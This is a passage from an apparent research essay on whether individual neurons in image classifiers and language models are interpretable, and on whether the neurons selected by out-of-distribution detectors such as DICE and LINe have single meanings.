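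In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents these ideas as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

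In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to a language model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

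That neuron has a consistent effect but responds to quite different inputs. The same distinction matters in the last layer of an image classifier, where a neuron always changes the logits in proportion to the same weights, whatever activates it. A detector has to determine whether an unfamiliar image activated the neuron for the usual reason, and it can't do that from the neuron's consistent effect.

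Other work on language models partly supports studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest.

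None of these results shows that the neurons DICE or LINe selects have single meanings. Most of the results concern hidden neurons in language models, while the detection papers use the final features of image classifiers such as ResNet-50. InceptionV1 is the closest match to these classifiers, but its last layer became easy to interpret only after Cammarata changed the architecture.

Tigges and colleagues' tests would be a good template for studying the neurons in those classifiers. They wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. They also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. One could describe LINe's top neurons from in-distribution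 images, predict their activations on new images, and remove the described feature from those images to see whether the activations fall.

Even a neuron with a clear meaning may not make a good detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
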